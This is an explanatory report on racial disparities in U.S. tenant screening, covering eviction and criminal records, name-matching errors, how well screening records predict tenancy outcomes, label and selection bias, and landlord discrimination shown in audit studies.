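To test whether landlords treat similar tenants differently, *Racial Discrimination in Eviction Filing* (Lodermeier, 2023) compares how much tenants owed when their landlords filed to evict them. It uses Philadelphia court records of cases from 2006 to 2019 in which the only complaint was unpaid rent. White tenants owed $2,477 in back rent on average, and minority tenants (mostly Black) owed $1,650. Minority tenants also had lower rents and different landlords, so Lodermeier compared tenants who had the same landlord and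 the same monthly rent. The minority tenants still owed 4.5 percent less, a difference she puts at $133.

Lodermeier's result is good evidence of unequal treatment, but the effect is modest. It accounts for about 9 percent of the original difference in back rent, and it doesn't show what share of the gap in filing rates comes from discrimination. She calculates that 24 percent of filings against minority tenants came while they owed less than the average white tenant with the same landlord and rent. That is not the share that discrimination caused, since many white tenants also owed less than the white average.

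She also looked at why landlords sued minority tenants sooner. Landlords generally needed less back rent to win a home back from a minority tenant, for reasons she doesn't try to identify, and they seemed to set their thresholds for suing accordingly. This fits a landlord who is predicting what will happen in court better than one who dislikes minority tenants, though either motive would lead the landlord to sue sooner.

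The other 91 percent of the difference in back rent reflects which landlords the tenants had and how much rent they paid. Some landlords sue far more readily than others. Hartley found that in Albuquerque and in South Bend, Indiana, more than half of the 2025 eviction filings came from 100 buildings. Landlords in the Atlanta area filed one eviction case for every four renter households, compared with one for every 20 in New York City.

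*The Racially Disparate Influence of Filing Fees on Eviction Rates* found that where eviction filing fees were $76 higher, filing rates were 1.71 percentage points lower, and that the effect appeared to be larger in majority-Black neighborhoods. Low fees also made landlords more likely to file repeatedly against the same tenant to collect rent. A Georgetown University study reported by DCist found that landlords in Washington, D.C., where filing cost $15, did the same, sometimes for a few hundred dollars in unpaid rent.

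Landlords have sensible reasons to file for eviction early. Cases can take months, and they may never recover the rent a tenant misses in the meantime. A filing may also persuade a tenant to pay, which avoids a move. But the next landlord sees only the filing, and can't tell a tenant who was too far behind to catch up from one whose landlord always files on the tenth of the month when rent is late.

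### An invented example

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 renters, and 100 people in each group are behind on rent by the same amount (these numbers are invented). Group A mostly rents from landlords who phone first and rarely sue, while Group B mostly rents from companies that sue quickly. A new landlord then rejects anyone with an eviction filing.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
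| Behind on rent | 100 | 100 |
| Behind on rent, with a filing | 30 | 60 |
| Behind on rent, with no filing | 70 | 40 |
| Share of the group that the rule rejects | 3% | 6% |

The rule rejects twice as many people from group B as from group A, although the two groups behaved identically. All 90 people it rejects had fallen behind, but the rule is unfair because most of the people in group A who had also fallen behind get through.

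The rule also works badly for the new landlord. Of the 970 people in group A with no filing, 70 were behind on rent, or 7.2 percent. In group B, 40 of 940 were behind, or 4.3 percent. A clean record is therefore a better sign in group B than in group A, but the landlord treats the two as equal.

Suppose instead that 200 people in group B had been behind and that landlords had filed against the same 60. Landlords would then have sued 30 percent of the late payers in both groups. The rule would still reject 3 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other, but the whole gap would come from more people in group B falling behind. You can't tell these two situations apart from the rejection rates alone, which is why studies like Lodermeier's, with data on what tenants owed, are useful.

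### Criminal records

A criminal record usually starts with an arrest. The police log it, prosecutors may file a charge, and a court eventually records a conviction, an acquittal or a dismissal. These entries can be stored in different databases, so a screening company may find the arrest and miss the dismissal. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, companies can generally report an arrest that led to no conviction for seven years, and a conviction indefinitely.

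*The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records in the United States* (Shannon et al., 2017) estimated that 33 percent of Black men had a felony conviction in 2010, compared with 8 percent of all adults. This comparison exaggerates the racial gap because the figure for all adults includes women, who have fewer convictions. *Demographic Patterns of Cumulative Arrest Prevalence by Ages 18 and 23* (Brame et al., 2014) compared men with men, using a national survey that asked young people about their arrests. By age 23, police had arrested 49 percent of Black men, 44 percent of Hispanic men and 38 percent of white men for something other than a minor traffic offense, a much smaller gap than in the felony figures. A landlord who rejected everyone with an arrest would also turn away more than a third of young white men.

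Policing accounts for more of the gap for some offenses than for others. Marijuana possession is the clearest case of unequal enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union's *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) found that police were 3.6 times as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for possession in 2018, although the two groups used marijuana at similar rates. Police search some neighborhoods and some people more than others, so they find more of the marijuana there.

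Violent crime is different, because a victim usually reports it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees* (2021) compared 2018 arrests with a survey in which victims described their attackers. Black people were about 13 percent of the population, 29 percent of the offenders whom victims described and 33 percent of the people arrested for nonfatal violent crimes. On these figures, most of the gap in arrests for violence reflects a gap in offending, whatever its causes, and a smaller part might come from policing.

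A rule against recent violent convictions produces a racial disparity, but policing bias probably explains only a small part of it. A rule against any drug arrest screens applicants largely by where police looked for drugs. Landlords who treat violent convictions and drug arrests alike lose much of their best argument for checking criminal records, which is the safety of other tenants.

Each of the three kinds of record can also worsen the others. A conviction makes it harder to find work, a lost job leads to missed card payments and then missed rent, and the landlord may sell the rent debt to a collector who reports it to the credit bureaus. A score that includes all of these may count the same misfortune several times.

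### Other people's records

Loose name matching also attaches strangers' records to applicants, and this is more likely to happen to people of color.

A looser rule for matching records to applicants finds more of their real records but also picks up other people's. According to the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), the screening company RealPage allegedly required an exact match only on the last name and accepted near matches on the first name, middle name and date of birth.

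Screening companies have an incentive to report doubtful negative records. A landlord who rents to someone with a serious record may blame the company for missing it, but will probably never find out about a good tenant the company wrongly flagged. In 2022, the CFPB suggested that companies may include poorly verified negative information because they assume landlords worry mainly about losses.

Benfer recounts several cases that *The New York Times* reported. RealPage identified Davone Jackson and his nine-year-old daughter as heroin traffickers. Samantha Johnson's report contained the criminal records of five other women, from states where she had never lived. A father and son, both named Glenn Patrick Thompson, became homeless after their report included the eviction of an unrelated woman, Patricia Thompson.

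Common surnames make these errors more likely, and Latino, Black and Asian Americans have less varied surnames than white Americans. The CFPB cites an analysis of the 2010 census in which 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it took 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. If the names on each list were equally common, two randomly chosen Hispanic people would be about 12 times as likely to share a listed name as two randomly chosen non-Hispanic white people. The ten most common surnames in each group covered 16.3 percent of Hispanic people and 4.5 percent of white people, and the patterns for Black and Asian Americans resembled the Hispanic one. Angela is also at risk because more than a million Americans have the surname Brown.

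Sharing a name harms an applicant only if someone else with that name has a record. Black Americans are more likely to have eviction and criminal records, so a Black applicant whose namesakes are mostly Black is more likely to be wrongly matched to one. Racial disparities in these records therefore worsen the effect of bad matching. There is no good estimate of how often this happens, so it is hard to say how much of the overall disparity comes from mismatches.

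Public records can be matched to people more accurately. Since July 2017, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion have added a public record to a credit report only if the record includes a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth. In April 2018, they stopped including civil judgments. Other screening companies still include them, so a judgment missing from the credit section of a screening report can still appear in its eviction section.

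The law on matching became less clear in May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew its opinion against name-only matching. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still applies, and courts can reach the same conclusion without the opinion.

### Dismissed, duplicated and sealed cases

Some errors start in the court's own files. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) examined 3.6 million eviction records from 12 states and found that, on average, 22 percent were ambiguous about how the case ended or misrepresented the tenant's history.

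People often quote this figure as though 22 percent of eviction records were simply wrong, or named the wrong person. It measures something else. NLIHC's *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020), a summary from the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, lists what the researchers counted:

- cases with no recorded outcome
- cases with an unclear outcome
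- duplicate entries for the same case
- repeated filings against the same tenant at the same address

It is debatable whether the repeated filings are inaccurate, because the landlord did file each time. But a tenant whose landlord filed four times in one year and never evicted her looks like someone who was evicted four times. Black renters face repeated filings more often, as the table above shows, so this problem probably affects them more.

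The share of records that are inaccurate or ambiguous also varies widely by state, from 7.4 percent in Connecticut to 46.6 percent in South Carolina. Correcting for these problems lowered South Carolina's eviction rate from 21.3 percent to 11.5 percent. Landlords therefore have much better reason to trust court records in Connecticut than in South Carolina, but they couldn't learn this from a typical screening report.

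Screening companies add errors of their own. In October 2023, TransUnion and its rental screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million ($11 million for consumers and a $4 million penalty) to settle a case brought by the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the complaint, the subsidiary bought eviction records from LexisNexis and didn't take reasonable steps to check them. Its reports sometimes omitted a dismissal that was months or years old, or stated that the landlord had won a case that the court had dismissed. Until April 2021, it often listed several steps in one case as separate evictions. It also labeled the amount a landlord had *claimed* as the "Judgment Amount", so if Angela's landlord had claimed $3,000, her report could have suggested that a court ordered her to pay it.

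The FTC called the TransUnion settlement its largest recovery in a tenant screening case. RealPage settled for $3 million in 2018 over how it matched criminal records, and AppFolio, which makes property management software, settled for $4.25 million in 2020 over inaccurate and outdated criminal and eviction records. TransUnion told WTOP (*TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks*, 2023) that it had worked with the agencies to change how it reports evictions and that it expected the changes to become standard in the industry. Companies that settle usually don't admit the allegations, so these cases are evidence of what regulators believed they could prove.

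The complaint against TransUnion also covered sealed records. When a court seals a case, it removes the file from public view, but a company that copied the file earlier still has it. Benfer counts 20 states and the District of Columbia with laws on sealing eviction records as of September 2025, though not all of those laws are in force. Courts rarely seal a file before the case ends, and by then several companies may have copied it. Even if a judge sealed Angela's case, the filing could still appear in her next report.

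Inaccurate records also hurt landlords. A landlord who rejects Angela because of another woman's theft conviction loses a tenant who pays. When the CFPB (2021) issued its opinion on name matching, its director pointed out that small landlords rely on screening companies to make sound decisions and often know little about the quality of what they are buying.

### Why deleting race does not remove the disparity

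In most cases, taking race out of the data can't close the gaps described in the sections above, because they appeared in data that never included race. Court files have no field for race, and U.S. law already bars lenders from using it in credit scores.

The invented example shows why. The new landlord considers only whether an applicant has a filing, so the disparity comes from the filings. If the landlord's spreadsheet had a column for group A or B, deleting it would not change the rule, which would still reject 3 percent of group A and 6 percent of group B.

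A statistical score might also infer race from other information, as Hepburn and colleagues did when they estimated defendants' race from surnames and neighborhoods. A screening model could do this without being designed to. If applicants from certain zip codes had more eviction filings in its training data, it would learn to give lower scores to applicants from those zip codes, including many Black applicants who had never missed a payment. A zip code used this way is a proxy for race. Deleting zip codes would help somewhat, but previous landlord, employer and type of debt can carry some of the same information.

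The Federal Reserve's 2007 report found little sign that the items used in credit scores serve as proxies for race. The Fed built a scoring model, then rebuilt it using only white borrowers. If an item such as the number of credit cards had predicted default mainly by signaling race, it should have lost its predictive power in the second model. But the scores hardly changed. The gap between Black and white borrowers came from real differences in the items, such as missed payments, so removing proxies for race would have done little to close it.

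Leaving race out of the data also makes a disparity harder to find. According to Connecticut Public, Pretium, an investment firm that owns rental houses, responded to a report about racial disparities in its eviction filings by saying that it offered equal opportunities to all residents and didn't track their race. Both statements could be true even if its filings fell far more heavily on Black tenants, and without data on race, Pretium would have no simple way to check. Graetz and colleagues note that mortgage lenders have to report borrowers' race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but private landlords have no similar duty.

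## Whether screening records predict how a tenancy goes

A screening record that counts against Black applicants more often might still help landlords avoid unpaid rent. If it does, ignoring it would lead to more failed tenancies, which someone would have to pay for. Otherwise, landlords would lose nothing by ignoring it.

### What a failed tenancy costs

*Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses rent ledgers for 5,809 tenancies between 2015 and 2019. The ledgers come from property management firms in low-income neighborhoods, mostly in Chicago and other Midwestern cities. Half of the tenants fell at least a month behind, and landlords moved to evict 24 percent. Tenants without a voucher left 13.8 percent of their rent unpaid, a higher loss rate than U.S. lenders typically see on credit cards or mortgages.

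Eviction adds to the loss. Humphries and colleagues estimate from landlords' behavior that filing a case costs a landlord the equivalent of two to three months' rent in legal fees, time and trouble. The apartment then sits empty for about two months, and the average evicted tenant leaves owing about three and a half months' rent. These losses total roughly eight months' rent, although the apartment would have sat empty for some time whenever the tenant left.

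Small landlords can bear less of this risk. Suppose each apartment has a 10 percent chance of an eviction in a given year (an invented figure) and each eviction costs eight months' rent. A company with 400 apartments will usually have between 28 and 52 evictions, which cost it 5 to 9 percent of its rent, a loss it can budget for. A landlord with four apartments has a 66 percent chance of no evictions, but a single one costs a sixth of the year's rent, and the mortgage is still due. Humphries and colleagues left this difference out of their model because the firms they studied manage hundreds of apartments, but they note that many smaller landlords can't insure against the risk.

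Landlords also worry about damage and about tenants who frighten their neighbors. Repairing a ruined kitchen can cost more than the security deposit, and good tenants may leave a building where they feel unsafe. The estimates above don't include these costs.

The ledgers also support the common-sense view that people who have missed rent are more likely to miss it again:

| Tenant's position | Share of later rent paid | Later repaid everything owed |
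|---|---|---|
| New tenant | 88.1% | n/a |
| One month behind for the first time | 78.1% | 38.7% |
| Two months behind for the first time | 58.8% | 10.6% |
| Three months behind for the first time | 41.5% | 3.2% |

Missed rent is good evidence, but these figures describe what happened later in the *same* tenancy. The landlord who was owed the money could see the missed payments, while the next landlord usually has only a credit file and some court records.

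### What it means for a record to predict

People who argue about screening often confuse three different findings. Suppose that 10 percent of all tenants end up owing rent.

- A record predicts *nothing* if 10 percent of tenants with the record and 10 percent of those without it end up owing rent.
- A record predicts *weakly* if the figures are, say, 15 percent and 9 percent. The difference is real, but 85 percent of the people with the record would have paid.
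- A record predicts *well but unequally* if it signals a high risk in one group and a much lower risk in another, such as 40 percent of white tenants with the record and 20 percent of Black tenants with it.

A screening record that doesn't predict how a tenancy goes only adds to a landlord's costs. One that predicts weakly is worth considering alongside other evidence but makes a poor cutoff. If a record predicts differently for different groups, using it can save the landlord money overall while misjudging one group, which is a failure of calibration.

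Critics often claim that screening records don't predict how a tenancy goes, when their evidence supports something weaker. Upturn told the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2023 that credit, criminal and eviction records "are not valid predictors of tenant outcomes". The National Consumer Law Center objects instead, in its 2025 fact sheet *What States Can Do to Regulate Tenant Screening*, that nobody has produced evidence that screening scores are predictive. That is a fair complaint about vendors who keep their tests private, but a lack of published evidence doesn't show that the scores don't predict outcomes.

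### Credit scores

The most detailed published figures come from *Risk versus reward*, a 2013 Experian white paper promoting the database of rent payments that the company sells. The paper covers nearly 755,000 residents who started leases between 2006 and 2012. It counts a lease as a default if it ended with an outstanding balance, a write-off or a debt in collection.

| Applicant's record | Default rate (vendor's figures) |
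|---|---|
| All residents | 7.33% |
| Credit score of 700 or more | 1.56% |
| Credit score of 501 to 699 | 11.20% |
| No credit score | 11.01% |
| No bad rental history | 5.96% |
| One past rent debt | 23.20% |
| Two or more past rent debts | 35.20% |

The scores are VantageScores on an old scale that ran from 501 to 990, so a 700 here is not the same as a 700 today.

Low scorers defaulted about seven times as often as high scorers. If these figures are right, credit scores do help predict whether tenants will default on rent, but they can still be a poor guide to any one applicant. A landlord who rejected everyone with a score below 700 would turn away about eight tenants who left owing nothing for every one who defaulted.

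Experian had a product to sell, and its figures don't adjust for income or rent. A low score may partly reflect a low income, which a landlord can check on a pay stub. The score may also predict defaults partly because it reflects old rent debts, which many debt collectors report to the credit bureaus, according to NCLC's *Salt in the Wound* (2022). Experian found that rental history mattered even among people with similar scores. Among residents with scores between 700 and 799, 7.31 percent of those with a bad rental history defaulted, compared with 1.76 percent of those with a good one.

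No independent published study appears to have tested general credit scores against missed rent. TransUnion and NCLC agree that nobody designed the scores to predict missed rent, but Experian's figures suggest that they can still do so.

TransUnion claims that its ResidentScore, which it sells to landlords, predicts evictions 15 percent better than a typical credit score. To judge that claim, a landlord would need to know how many more evictions the score correctly predicts for the same number of rejected applicants. Credit scores do leave out income, and LeaseRunner (2026) says this makes them the wrong measure of whether a tenant can afford the rent. LeaseRunner is a rival that sells income checks, so it has a commercial interest in that argument.

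Other vendor studies test the reverse, whether rent payments help predict loan defaults. According to National Mortgage News' *Rental data may improve credit model predictability by 10% or more*, a TransUnion study of a million consumers found that adding rent payments to credit data improved predictions of serious loan delinquency by at least 10 percent. VantageScore, which makes credit scores, reports that adding on-time rent payments helped its model identify 11 percent more defaults. These results suggest that paying rent and repaying loans are related habits, or depend on the same finances, but they don't show how well a credit score predicts whether a tenant will pay rent.

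Credit scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with rent. TransUnion's *How Student Loan Stress Is Reshaping the Rental Market* describes a jump in reported student loan delinquency, from 1.4 percent in December 2024 to 32 percent in May 2025. The federal government had resumed reporting missed payments after a long pandemic pause, so many scores fell at once. A renter already behind on a student loan could fall below a landlord's cutoff without missing any rent.

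Credit scores seem to predict missed rent only weakly for individual applicants, and the evidence for this comes from vendors. A record of past rent debt looks more informative, but about three in four people with one such debt did not default again.

### Eviction records

A recent eviction filing is usually a sign of real money trouble. In the ledgers that Humphries and colleagues studied, 90 percent of tenants owed at least a month's rent when the landlord filed. Using a model, the researchers estimated that if the landlord had let these tenants stay, 85 percent would have missed at least three of the next 12 months' rent and 15 percent would have resumed paying. This is the best evidence that landlords have reason to take filings seriously.

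Evidence about a tenant in the same apartment at the same rent may not predict how that tenant will do in a new one. A tenant who lost a job and couldn't pay $900 in March might have a new job and a $700 apartment a year later. Experian's figures on past rent debt do cover people's later tenancies, but a tenant can have an eviction filing without owing rent, as Angela Brown does. No study here tests whether a six-year-old filing, or a dismissed one, predicts missed rent with a new landlord.

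Eviction filings also cover very different cases. Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit from Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022) reports that courts in Washington, D.C., dismissed 69 percent of eviction filings for nonpayment in 2018, and that only 5.5 percent ended in a forced move. A filing alone therefore doesn't show that the tenancy failed. Shelterforce, a magazine on affordable housing, goes further and concludes that filings don't show whether the tenant did anything wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because a landlord may drop a case after the tenant pays late.

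The lack of an eviction filing is also weak evidence that a tenant pays reliably. More than half of the tenants in the ledgers who fell a month behind never faced an eviction case, and tenants whom landlords didn't try to evict accounted for 38 percent of the unpaid rent. A rule that rejects applicants with filings would not screen out any of these tenants.

A recent eviction filing probably predicts missed rent, at least in the short term. There is too little evidence to say whether older and dismissed filings predict it weakly or not at all.

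### Criminal records

*Success in Housing* (Warren, 2019) is the main study of whether criminal records predict how a tenancy goes. Four nonprofit landlords in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area commissioned it from Wilder Research because they doubted that applicants with convictions were as risky as many owners assumed. It covers 10,509 households that lived in the landlords' buildings between March 2010 and June 2017. In 28 percent of them, at least one adult had a conviction when they applied.

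Warren classified each tenancy by the reason it ended. A negative outcome usually meant that the household broke the lease through its behavior, left without notice or didn't pay the rent. Of households with a conviction, 25 percent had a negative outcome, compared with 9 percent of those without one.

That gap overstates how well a conviction predicts a negative outcome, because the two groups differed in other ways. Households with a conviction were younger and poorer, and more of them were single adults without children. Warren used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same, to account for income, household type, age, sex, race, subsidy and features of the building. Similar households with no conviction would have had a negative outcome 17 percent of the time, so these other differences account for about half of the gap.

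Warren then tested 15 types of offense, and four had a statistically significant effect:

| Conviction | Increase in the chance of a negative outcome |
|---|---|
| Major drug offenses, such as dealing | 9 percentage points |
| Property offenses, such as theft | 6 points |
| Assault | 5 points |
| Fraud | 4 points |

The evidence for major drug offenses and assault was weaker, since their effects were significant only by a lenient test. You would expect one or two of the 15 offense types to pass that test by chance even if none had any effect. The other 11 types, including marijuana possession, drunk driving, disorderly conduct and domestic violence, had no significant effect.

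The effects also faded with time. A felony in the two years before moving in raised the chance of a negative outcome by 10 percentage points, and one from two to five years before raised it by 6. A misdemeanor in the two years before moving in raised it by 5. Warren found no significant effect from older felonies or misdemeanors. This is evidence against a seven-year lookback period for most convictions, and stronger evidence against an unlimited one.

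An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real, however. Other violent offenses, which include robbery and homicide, had an estimated effect of 4 points, the same as fraud. Too few tenants had such convictions to measure the effect precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point decrease to an 11-point increase, so this result offers little reassurance to a landlord who worries about violent crime.

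Warren thinks the study overstates the effect of convictions because it had no data on each tenant's housing history, job, mental health or drug use. When she added a rough measure of how strictly each building screened for housing history, the effects of convictions shrank. On the other hand, the landlords had already screened out people with the most serious records, and the study includes no one convicted of arson or a major sex crime. About half of the households also lived in buildings with intensive support services, which most private landlords don't offer.

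Suppose a landlord accepts 100 households in which someone has a felony from the past two years, the riskiest record in the study. On Warren's figures, 27 will have a negative outcome, 10 more than among 100 similar households without such a record. Warren argues that the value to society of housing all 100 outweighs this risk. She may be right, but the landlord bears the losses from the 10 extra negative outcomes, while other people get most of the benefit.

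The safety of other tenants is the usual reason for checking criminal records, but it is the least studied outcome. An official in HUD's research office wrote in 2022 that he had not yet found any research on tenant screening that focused on the risk of harm to other tenants or the property. Warren's lease violations come closest to measuring this risk, but they could include noise as well as violence. Vendors still sell predictions of behavior, and TechEquity's California survey found that 20 percent of landlords received one, such as the risk that an applicant would pay late or leave early.

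For most older and minor convictions, the best available study found no sign that the record helps predict how a tenancy will go once a landlord has the rest of the application. Some recent convictions are weak predictors. Criminal records would be more useful to a landlord who knew nothing else about an applicant, but landlords nearly always know the applicant's income and who will live in the apartment.

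### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A vendor can test a score honestly and still get a misleading answer if the outcome it tests against is biased. In the previous section's invented example, 100 of every 1,000 renters in each group were behind on rent, but landlords filed against 30 of them in group A and 60 in group B.

1. A vendor wants to predict unpaid rent but has no rent ledgers, so it uses eviction filings instead.
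2. Its model finds that renters from group B's neighborhoods have a 6 percent risk and those from group A's have a 3 percent risk.
3. The vendor checks the model against the next year's filings. Landlords haven't changed their habits, so the filing rates are again 6 percent and 3 percent.
4. The model passes its test perfectly, even though the true rate of unpaid rent is 10 percent in both groups.

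This is label bias, because the outcome used to test the score depends on a landlord's decision to sue. More data of the same kind would make the vendor more confident in the wrong answer. The vendor would have to test the score against a record that doesn't depend on that decision, such as the rent ledger.

A screening score that counts each eviction filing separately could rate former public housing tenants as riskier partly because housing agencies sue repeatedly. Leung et al. (2023) examined hundreds of thousands of eviction cases from 2010 to 2016. Public housing tenants paid much lower rents than the most similar private renters but were equally likely to face a filing. Among tenants who faced a filing, 46.8 percent of those in public housing faced repeated filings at the same address, compared with 28.4 percent of private tenants.

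Vendors can reduce this bias by predicting other outcomes along with evictions. TransUnion says ResidentScore predicts evictions, three or more late payments, and payments that fail for insufficient funds over a 12-month lease. Including late payments should help because they depend less on the landlord's choices than evictions do, but some bias remains because the score still predicts evictions.

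### The applicants nobody accepted

Landlords find out how a tenancy goes only if they accept the applicant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study of tenant outcomes described above.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for apartments and a vendor scores them all. The 600 above the cutoff move in, and 30 of them (5 percent) default. Landlords reject most of the 400 below the cutoff but accept 40 who have excellent references, and four of those (10 percent) default. The vendor then advertises that low scorers are twice as likely to default.

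The vendor doesn't know whether the other 360 would have paid. Its data are consistent with a true default rate for low scorers anywhere from 1 percent, if all of them would have paid, to 91 percent, if none would have.

The answer is probably somewhere in between, but it is hard to tell whether the vendor overstates or understates how well its score works. Landlords chose the 40 for their references, so the 360 may well be riskier, in which case the vendor may be understating it. But landlords may also accept low scorers mostly in buildings they struggle to fill, where tenants default for reasons unrelated to their scores. In that case, the vendor is overstating it. A larger sample doesn't help if it still includes only people who got an apartment, as is true of the more than 2.9 million residents behind TransUnion's model.

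A vendor could solve the problem by paying landlords to accept a random sample of applicants who scored below the cutoff and covering any losses. Changes in the law can also create something like an experiment. In *The "Scarlet E"*, Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) studied an Illinois law under which courts sealed new eviction cases from May 2021 through March 2022. Only 0.4 percent of the cases sealed at filing appeared in a screening company's data, so landlords were unlikely to reject those tenants because of the filing.

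Liao and colleagues studied how a public record affects tenants but not whether those tenants paid their next landlord. Tenants with a public filing were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year and 3.1 points more likely to be living with friends or relatives out of hardship. The researchers found no clear effect on tenants' finances within two years, so there is still little evidence that a public record makes people worse at paying rent. Future studies could link the tenants with sealed cases to later rent ledgers to see how applicants whom landlords normally reject would have done.

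### Whether a record means the same for everyone

None of these studies directly tests whether a record predicts equally well for Black and white tenants. Experian's paper doesn't break down its results by race. Warren found that a household's racial makeup had no significant effect on its outcome, but she didn't report whether a conviction carried the same risk for tenants of different races. When the Federal Reserve rebuilt its credit scoring model using only white borrowers, the scores hardly changed, but that model predicted loan defaults rather than how tenancies go.

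Eviction filings are the screening record whose predictive value is most likely to differ by race. Lodermeier found that when landlords in Philadelphia sued, minority tenants owed 4.5 percent less than white tenants with the same landlord and rent. If that happens elsewhere, a filing would suggest a slightly smaller debt for a Black tenant than for a white one, but the difference is too small to make filings meaningless.

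There is a much stronger reason to expect unequal prediction for voucher holders. Suppose Angela's rent is $1,500 a month, of which the housing agency pays $1,100 and she pays $400. If she misses three months, the landlord loses $1,200, but would lose $4,500 if a tenant without a voucher did the same. A credit score might help predict whether Angela will pay her $400, but it can't predict whether the agency will pay its $1,100. A landlord who treats the whole rent as at risk estimates the potential loss at nearly four times its actual size.

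A voucher holder's credit history may be out of date. Voucher holders usually pay about 30 percent of their income for housing, and the housing agency can lower their payment if their income falls. Debts from before the voucher show how they coped when they had to pay the full rent themselves.

In the ledgers, landlords collected 96.7 percent of the rent for tenants with vouchers and 86.2 percent for those without. They moved to evict 11.9 percent of voucher holders and 30.1 percent of other tenants. The rent figures somewhat overstate what landlords collected for voucher holders, because Humphries and colleagues assumed that the agency always paid its share. If we assume that share was 70 percent of the rent, voucher holders left about 11 percent of their own share unpaid, not much less than the 13.8 percent for other tenants. Voucher holders were therefore not necessarily much better at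 paying, but landlords lost far less when a voucher holder didn't pay.

Upturn says that vouchers "guarantee rental payments", but they guarantee only the agency's share. Landlords can reasonably reply that a tenant may lose the voucher, damage the apartment or fall behind on their own share, and about one in eight voucher holders in the ledgers faced eviction. A credit score could help predict some of these problems. But a vendor would have to test how well it predicts whether voucher holders pay their own share of the rent before a landlord had good reason to apply the same cutoff to Angela as to everyone else.

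## Stereotypes when a landlord or a language model judges applicants

Most records in a tenant's file are weak predictors, so they rarely show whether someone will be a good tenant. Whoever decides has to rely on their own idea of a good tenant. One landlord imagines a quiet couple with office jobs, and another imagines someone who fixes a dripping tap without calling. If the imagined tenant also has a race, an accent or a certain kind of name, two applicants with identical files can get different answers.

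A landlord's stereotypes are a separate problem from biased records, and either one can hurt Angela Brown without the other.

Suppose Angela is Black and a landlord turns her down. Her race could have contributed in at least three ways:

- *Prejudice*: the landlord doesn't want Black tenants, whatever their records show.
- *Statistical discrimination*: the landlord uses a group's average to judge a person. He has heard that Black renters face eviction more often, so he assumes Angela is a risk without checking.
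- *Over-reliance on a score*: the landlord sees "high risk" on the screening report and doesn't ask why. Race comes in through the records behind the score.

Black renters face more eviction filings than white renters, but in the data from Hepburn and colleagues, about 94 percent of Black renters faced none in a given year. Statistical discrimination is tempting because the average can be accurate, but a landlord who goes by the average turns away Black renters with no filings because of filings against other people.

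The right remedy depends on how a landlord judges applicants. A landlord who relies on group averages may stop once he can see an applicant's own rent payments, but more detail won't sway one who is prejudiced or looks only at the screening score. Hiding records can backfire if landlords then guess from race, as a study of Minneapolis suggests they did after the city restricted background checks.

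### How landlords respond to a name

The largest test of American landlords signaled renters' race or ethnicity only through their names. Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins (2021), in *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market*, sent 25,428 inquiries from fictitious renters to the managers of 8,476 apartments listed online in the 50 largest U.S. rental markets. Each manager received three inquiries over three days, in random order, one each from a renter with a typically Black, Hispanic or white name, such as Shanice, Pedro or Aubrey.

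This design is called a correspondence audit. The messages were standard inquiries, so if managers consistently answer Aubrey more often than Shanice, the name must be the reason. Comparing real applicants wouldn't show this, because they also differ in income, credit and the apartments they choose.

*Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports that property managers answered 60 percent of messages sent under white names. The response rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for Black names and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic names. The gaps varied widely by city. In Chicago, managers answered 63.5 percent of white inquirers and about 43 percent of Black ones. At those rates, a Black renter would have to write to about 23 managers to get ten replies, compared with 16 for a white renter. The largest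 gap for Hispanic renters was 13.7 points, in Louisville.

A name can suggest class as well as race, so the researchers chose names that also varied in how educated the mothers of children with those names tend to be. The mothers' education made no overall difference to the response rate, which makes it less likely that managers were reacting to class alone.

Audits like this usually can't show whether a missing reply affects who gets the home, but Christensen and colleagues looked up who eventually moved in. If a manager hadn't answered the Black or Hispanic inquirer, the next tenant was 17.3 percent less likely to be Black or Hispanic. Some of that could reflect neighborhoods where few Black or Hispanic renters apply, but it suggests that replies are related to who gets the home.

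The same team found a much bigger gap in an earlier experiment in areas with major sources of toxic air pollution. *Housing Discrimination and the Toxics Exposure Gap in the United States* (Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins, 2022) reports that renters with Black or Hispanic names were 41 percent less likely than those with white names to get a response about homes in the less polluted locations. There is also evidence of discrimination in Canada, where a 2025 audit in Toronto by Akaabre, Hackworth and Keckesova found that Black applicants received positive responses nearly 12 percentage points less often than white ones.

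These experiments show that some applicants lose an apartment before anyone opens their file, so a fairer screening score would not help them. The experiments can't separate prejudice from statistical discrimination. A manager who ignores Shanice might dislike Black people or might expect her to have bad credit, and either motive would produce the same non-reply. They also can't identify which managers discriminated, because 40 percent of the messages from white names also went unanswered.

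### What landlords say they look for

Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon interviewed and observed 157 landlords who rented out cheaper homes in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, D.C. The American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* (2021) notes that these landlords were often choosing among applicants of the same race because their neighborhoods were so segregated. In such a market, discrimination usually means that a Black applicant has to prove she doesn't fit the landlord's stereotype, rather than that the landlord picks a white applicant over her.

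The researchers found two main ways of choosing tenants. In one, large professional managers entered an applicant's income, credit and history into a computer that returned an answer. In an interview for Local Housing Solutions' *How Do Landlords' Screening Processes Discriminate Against Tenants?* (2024), Garboden explained that these managers had little authority to overrule the computer, partly because exceptions could expose the company to a fair housing lawsuit.

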